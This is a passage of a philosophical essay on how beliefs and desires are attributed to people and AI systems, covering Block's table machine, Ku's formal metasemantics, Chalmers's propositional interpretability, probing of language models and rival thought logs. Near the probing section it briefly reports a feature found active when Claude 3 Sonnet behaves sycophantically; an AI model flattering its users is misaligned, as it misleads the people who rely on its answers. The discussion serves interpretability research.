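Nobody could build this machine as described. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and a conversation contains 100 of them, the list needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only needs to be logically possible.

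The machine also shows that Lewis's definition requires more than behaviour. Suppose we tell Aunt Bertha that it is raining. She forms a belief that affects what she says about umbrellas, the washing and the walk to the bus. If she lost the belief, all these answers would change. The machine has no single state like this. Its list has separate entries for the conversation in which we go on to ask about umbrellas and the one in which we ask about the washing, so a misprint in the first would not affect the second. Lewis can therefore deny that the machine believes it is raining.

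Lewis does have to exclude one gerrymandered state, having reached *some* point in the list at which Aunt Bertha would have believed it was raining. If this state counted as a cause of the machine's answers, the machine might fit the definition. His reason would be that such a state is too unnatural to cause anything.

Another of Block's examples is more awkward for functionalists. A computer calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to make a robot behave as that person would. Block thinks this computer is not intelligent either, because it is only calculating trajectories. But if the calculation is detailed enough, its parts may affect one another in the same pattern as the person's brain states. A functionalist who thinks only this pattern matters has to disagree with Block.

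### The interpretivist's reply

Dennett's interpretivism seems to imply that the table machine has beliefs, because we can predict its replies by treating it as a rational agent, just as well as we can predict Aunt Bertha's. An interpretivist could accept this and add that we will never meet such a machine.

Hanoch Ben-Yami replies differently in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that someone else whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but we need to know about the whispering to see that the words are not the man's own. If "behaviour" includes where the words come from, Ben-Yami and Block are relying on much the same facts.

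We could also require an intelligent system to reply without searching an astronomically long list. Block answers that this gives up the behaviourist view, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. The condition can be weak. Block allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and claims only that *some* ways of producing sensible replies do not count as intelligent.

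### Inside a commuter's head

Block's machine raises the question of whether a system has any beliefs at all. With the two commuters, we assume that both have beliefs and ask which one has credence 0.5 in rain and dislikes getting wet to degree 10, and which has credence 0.1 and dislikes it to degree 50.

Suppose we looked inside a commuter's brain and found two states. One, r, gets stronger when the forecast is bad. The other, w, gets stronger when she puts a manuscript in her bag. Her brain multiplies the two strengths, and she takes the umbrella if the result is large enough. Their causes suggest that r is the belief and w the desire. But we still don't know what number to assign to the strength of each. If we divide our scale for r by five and multiply our scale for w by five, the product stays the same, and our description of the first commuter becomes our description of the second.

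Now suppose we find a third state, s, which gets stronger when the forecast is good. Suppose also that r and s are equally strong today. If her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1, and we use the same scale for both states, each credence is 0.5. Her dislike of getting wet is then 10, so she is the first commuter.

We could not have made this progress by watching her choose. But someone could still insist that the same strength means 0.1 in r and 0.9 in s. To reject this, we have to assume that a simpler way of reading the brain is more likely to be right. We also assumed that her credences obey the laws of probability. We can use the inner states to decide between the two interpretations only if we make these assumptions, and a real brain may not contain such neatly organized states.

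### Ku's decision algorithms

June Ku turned assumptions of this kind into a general procedure in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. She wrote it as computer code to specify exactly what it would mean for an artificial system to act on human values. She takes as given unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, much as Lewis took as given all the physical facts about Karl.

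The first stage looks for a *decision algorithm*, which describes a brain in terms of credences and preferences instead of bare physical states. Ku selects it by these tests:

- *Causal match*: the algorithm should have the same structure as the brain's causal processes. Roughly, its states should correspond to states of the brain, and should lead to one another as the brain's states do. This has to hold for all possible inputs, not just those the brain has received.
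- *Compression*: the algorithm should give the shortest description of the brain's behaviour.
- *Charity*: the algorithm should make the person as coherent and as good at pursuing their preferences as possible.

Each candidate algorithm already contains both credences and preferences, so Ku identifies them jointly and does not have to find either first.

The causal test would distinguish Aunt Bertha from the table machine, because an algorithm with a separate credence in rain would match only her brain. The test also limits charity, since we cannot interpret a forgetful Pia as more rational by attributing to her a desire to get wet if no state of her brain plays that role. Compression would count against using different scales for r and s in the commuter's brain.

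We cannot use causal match and compression to distinguish wanting something from wanting to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann found that reversing both what an agent wants and how it pursues its goals leaves its behaviour the same and makes the description hardly any longer. The reversed algorithm would also match the same brain states, so only the principle of charity rules it out.

The second stage assigns contents, because so far we may know that a state is a credence but not what it is a credence in. Ku begins with sensory states, each of which refers to its own occurrence, and builds other contents from these by logical and causal combination. For example, Pia's belief about rain might be about whatever causes certain sights, a pattering sound and a feeling of wetness.

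Ku says we should take a belief to be about more than sensations if this more complicated content better explains how the person reasons and acts. If Pia only wanted not to *feel* wet, a drug that numbed her skin would do as well as an umbrella. If she refuses the drug because the rain would still soak her, her desire is probably about the cause of the feeling.

Nobody has applied the procedure to a brain. Ku estimated that about 42% of the code's procedures had an automated test, and noted that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on existing ones. The procedure uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure compression, which no program can calculate in general, though she suggests using an approximation. Her proposal is therefore best understood as a definition, like Lewis's, though far more detailed.

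### Whose standard makes an explanation better

After Ku presented her ideas again in a 2021 talk, a critic doubted that we can find out what people want by studying their brains alone. If a thermostat uses a metal spring to open and close a switch, we cannot say whether its goal is to warm the room or to cool it until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The critic thought that human desires also depend on what the brain is connected to.

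Ku replied that the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states, and that a system has to reason about causes before we can say it represents anything else. She also distinguished what a thought refers to from its meaning. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning. For Ku, a thought's content is a rule for what the thought would refer to in each possible world. This rule depends only on the brain, and together with the surroundings it determines what the thought actually refers to.

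This position is consistent, but it differs from the simple umbrella theory, in which N₁ is about rain partly because real dark clouds cause it. If Pia had spent her life connected to a perfect simulation, Ku could say that her belief had the same content but referred to something else. Someone who thinks that content comes from outside causes would say that the content itself was different.

The critic also asked what makes one explanation of a brain better than another. A being who knew the position of every particle could predict which button Pia will press without mentioning her beliefs or desires, and could predict much about her brain that psychology leaves out. So when Ku called one interpretation a better explanation, the critic asked, "better explanation for whom?" The critic would want to tell such a being to interpret people by their own standards.

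Ku had already said in the same discussion that physical states count as beliefs and desires if they play the right role. That seems correct as far as it goes, since Pia's states still play their roles even if somebody can predict her without mentioning them. But the question is a good one to ask about compression and charity, because the shortest description depends on the language we use and the facts we want to describe, and charity depends on what counts as reasonable. Ku has to choose these standards in advance. Her definition need not be circular as long as she can write them down without words like "believe" and "want", and writing them as code is one way to check.

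### Looking for beliefs in language models

Nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain, but researchers have something close to one for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers can inspect and change the numbers inside them, including the *activations*, temporary patterns that arise as the model processes text.

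Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using this access to find out which attitudes a system has and to which propositions, a project he calls *propositional interpretability*. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a system that represented "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

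The aim is to produce a *thought log*, a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the move.

Chalmers thinks that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to be active when there are cats around. The system uses the state to represent cats if the state leads to behaviour directed at cats. He also says that, roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He thinks some version of this principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. So in principle he treats belief and desire jointly, but the methods available in early 2025 were mostly for finding beliefs alone.

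One such method is *probing*, in which researchers train a small separate program to work out from a model's activations whether some statement is true. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, which showed that the activations carried information about the board. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a white piece where there had been a black one, the model's moves changed to suit the new position.

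The second result is better evidence that the model has something like beliefs about the board, because it shows that the model uses the information. But to say that its moves suited the new position, we need to assume that it is trying to make legal moves, which is reasonable given how it was trained. If it were trying to make illegal moves, the same change in its moves would suggest different beliefs. So we can infer the model's beliefs from this experiment only after assuming a goal.

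Chalmers points out that it is not clear how to probe for goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the answer. They can look at the board to see whether a square is black, but they would need independent evidence of the model's goals.

Other methods leave similar gaps. Researchers altered one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its output then included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But its completion of "Rome has a tower called" did not mention the Eiffel Tower. The altered state had some of the effects of a belief but not others. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that the feature might equally reflect a goal of being sycophantic or a habit, since people can flatter without having the concept of flattery.

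### Quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers doubt that language models have minds, so discussions of what a model believes often become arguments about whether it has a mind. To avoid this, Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as showing that it believes that p. Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. An interpretivist would say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining new terms. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful because we can say that Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists without deciding whether it really wants anything.

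We attribute quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires together, and do not need to find any internal feature first. But the cases that made internal states seem relevant then arise again. Block's table machine has the same quasi-beliefs as Aunt Bertha, since it talks just as she does. The underdetermination also remains, since we would again be interpreting behaviour alone. Chalmers requires the interpretation scheme to be "appropriate", and any criteria for deciding between rival interpretations would have to be part of what "appropriate" means.

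Chalmers also has to say whose behaviour we are interpreting. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. If so, when a model gives different answers in two conversations, the answers may come from two quasi-agents rather than from one that contradicts itself.

### Representations and dispositions to act

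In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have genuine beliefs, desires and intentions. They first consider whether the models have inner representations of the world, and then whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

They are confident that a model's activations represent things. They argue that the activations meet conditions from several leading theories: they carry information about the world, affect what the model does, and support sensible reasoning. The structure of the activations can also mirror the structure of what they represent, as it does with colours. Training also provides the history of selection that Millikan's and Papineau's theories require, and this history is easier to establish than what benefited our ancestors.

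Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that these representations are beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act. They ask whether a chatbot's output is stable enough that the pursuit of goals best explains it. Its behaviour in games suggests that it may be, but they think the evidence is inconclusive. This order of investigation seems right, because a representation of the Othello board can be a promising candidate for a belief before we know what goals the model has. Whether it is a belief depends on how it combines with those goals to produce moves.

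### Whether behaviour should come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers rely too much on examining internal states. They describe a common method in which researchers list the features of beliefs, desires and intentions separately, then check which list an internal state satisfies. On one proposed list, beliefs should be mostly accurate, fit together, appear across many topics and guide behaviour.

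Separate lists of conditions for belief and desire would bring back the circularity that Harman complained of. One condition for desire is that a system should tend to act in ways that would satisfy the desire if its beliefs were true. Researchers cannot check this until they have identified the beliefs, and they cannot check whether beliefs guide behaviour properly without some idea of what the system wants. They can avoid this problem by testing candidates for both at once, as in a Ramsey sentence.

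Friedman and Duede have a different objection. A probe that seems to detect whether a model thinks a statement is true may instead detect whether experts widely believe it, or something else that usually goes with truth. Some early probes, for example, failed on sentences containing "not". Later ones did better, but even a good probe may not distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond only to evidence, so to tell them apart we need to see how the system behaves as the stakes change.

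They recommend varying the prompts, the tools a model can use, its earlier conversation and its training, and using the results to guide the search inside the model. Their example is research on fish that locate objects using electric fields. Biologists had been applying signals to the whole fish until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

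Changing the stakes can help separate belief from acceptance, but only if we know something about what the system wants. Suppose an assistant has credence 0.9 that a file has a backup. Deleting the file gains it 1 unit of utility if there is a backup and loses it L units if there isn't. The expected utility of deleting is 0.9 − 0.1L, so it should delete the file if L is less than 9 and keep it if L is more. It will therefore act as if the backup exists when the file matters little, but not when the file matters a lot, even though its credence stays the same. An observer who didn't know how much it minded losing files could easily mistake this change in behavior for a sign of acceptance.

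Evidence about intentions is ambiguous in a similar way. When a model plans to end a line of verse with "hat", an internal feature for "cat" may also affect how it writes the line. This could mean that the model has not committed to "hat", but Friedman and Duede point out that people who have made a plan often keep a second option open and let it influence how they carry out the plan.

They think internal methods have some use but do not provide the most important evidence. They also think researchers can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, without deciding whether it has beliefs. Researchers who do want to decide this can learn more from behaviour and internal evidence together than from either alone. Behaviour in varied conditions shows what a state does, and changing the state directly shows that it caused the behaviour.

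### Rival thought logs

The conference paper *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the old problem of indeterminacy as an objection to thought logging. If the right attitudes are those that best rationalise a system's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. The log would then have no unique list of attitudes to record, and its entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or defend much stricter constraints.

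The chess program's log records that the program wants to win and has credence 0.8 that the queen move will win. A rival log could record that the program wants to *lose* and has credence 0.8 that the move will lose, which would also explain the move.

Looking at the program's internal states could help decide between interpretations. Suppose a probe finds a state that is active when the program has a winning position, and the program chooses moves that it expects to produce that state. By Chalmers's information principle, the state represents winning, so the program wants to win. On the rival interpretation, the state is a belief about losing that is nearly always false. We reject this interpretation because we assume that beliefs are mostly true in normal conditions, which is a form of charity. So Chalmers does have a constraint on interpretation, but interpretivists use it too.

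We may not be able to determine from the same evidence whether the program's credence is 0.8 or 0.6, since a different credence with different utilities might explain the move and fit the internal states just as well. In writing a log, we could follow Lewis's later rule, on which attitudes are indeterminate only where the best interpretations conflict. We would then record that the program wants to win and thinks the queen move gives it a good chance, but leave out the number.
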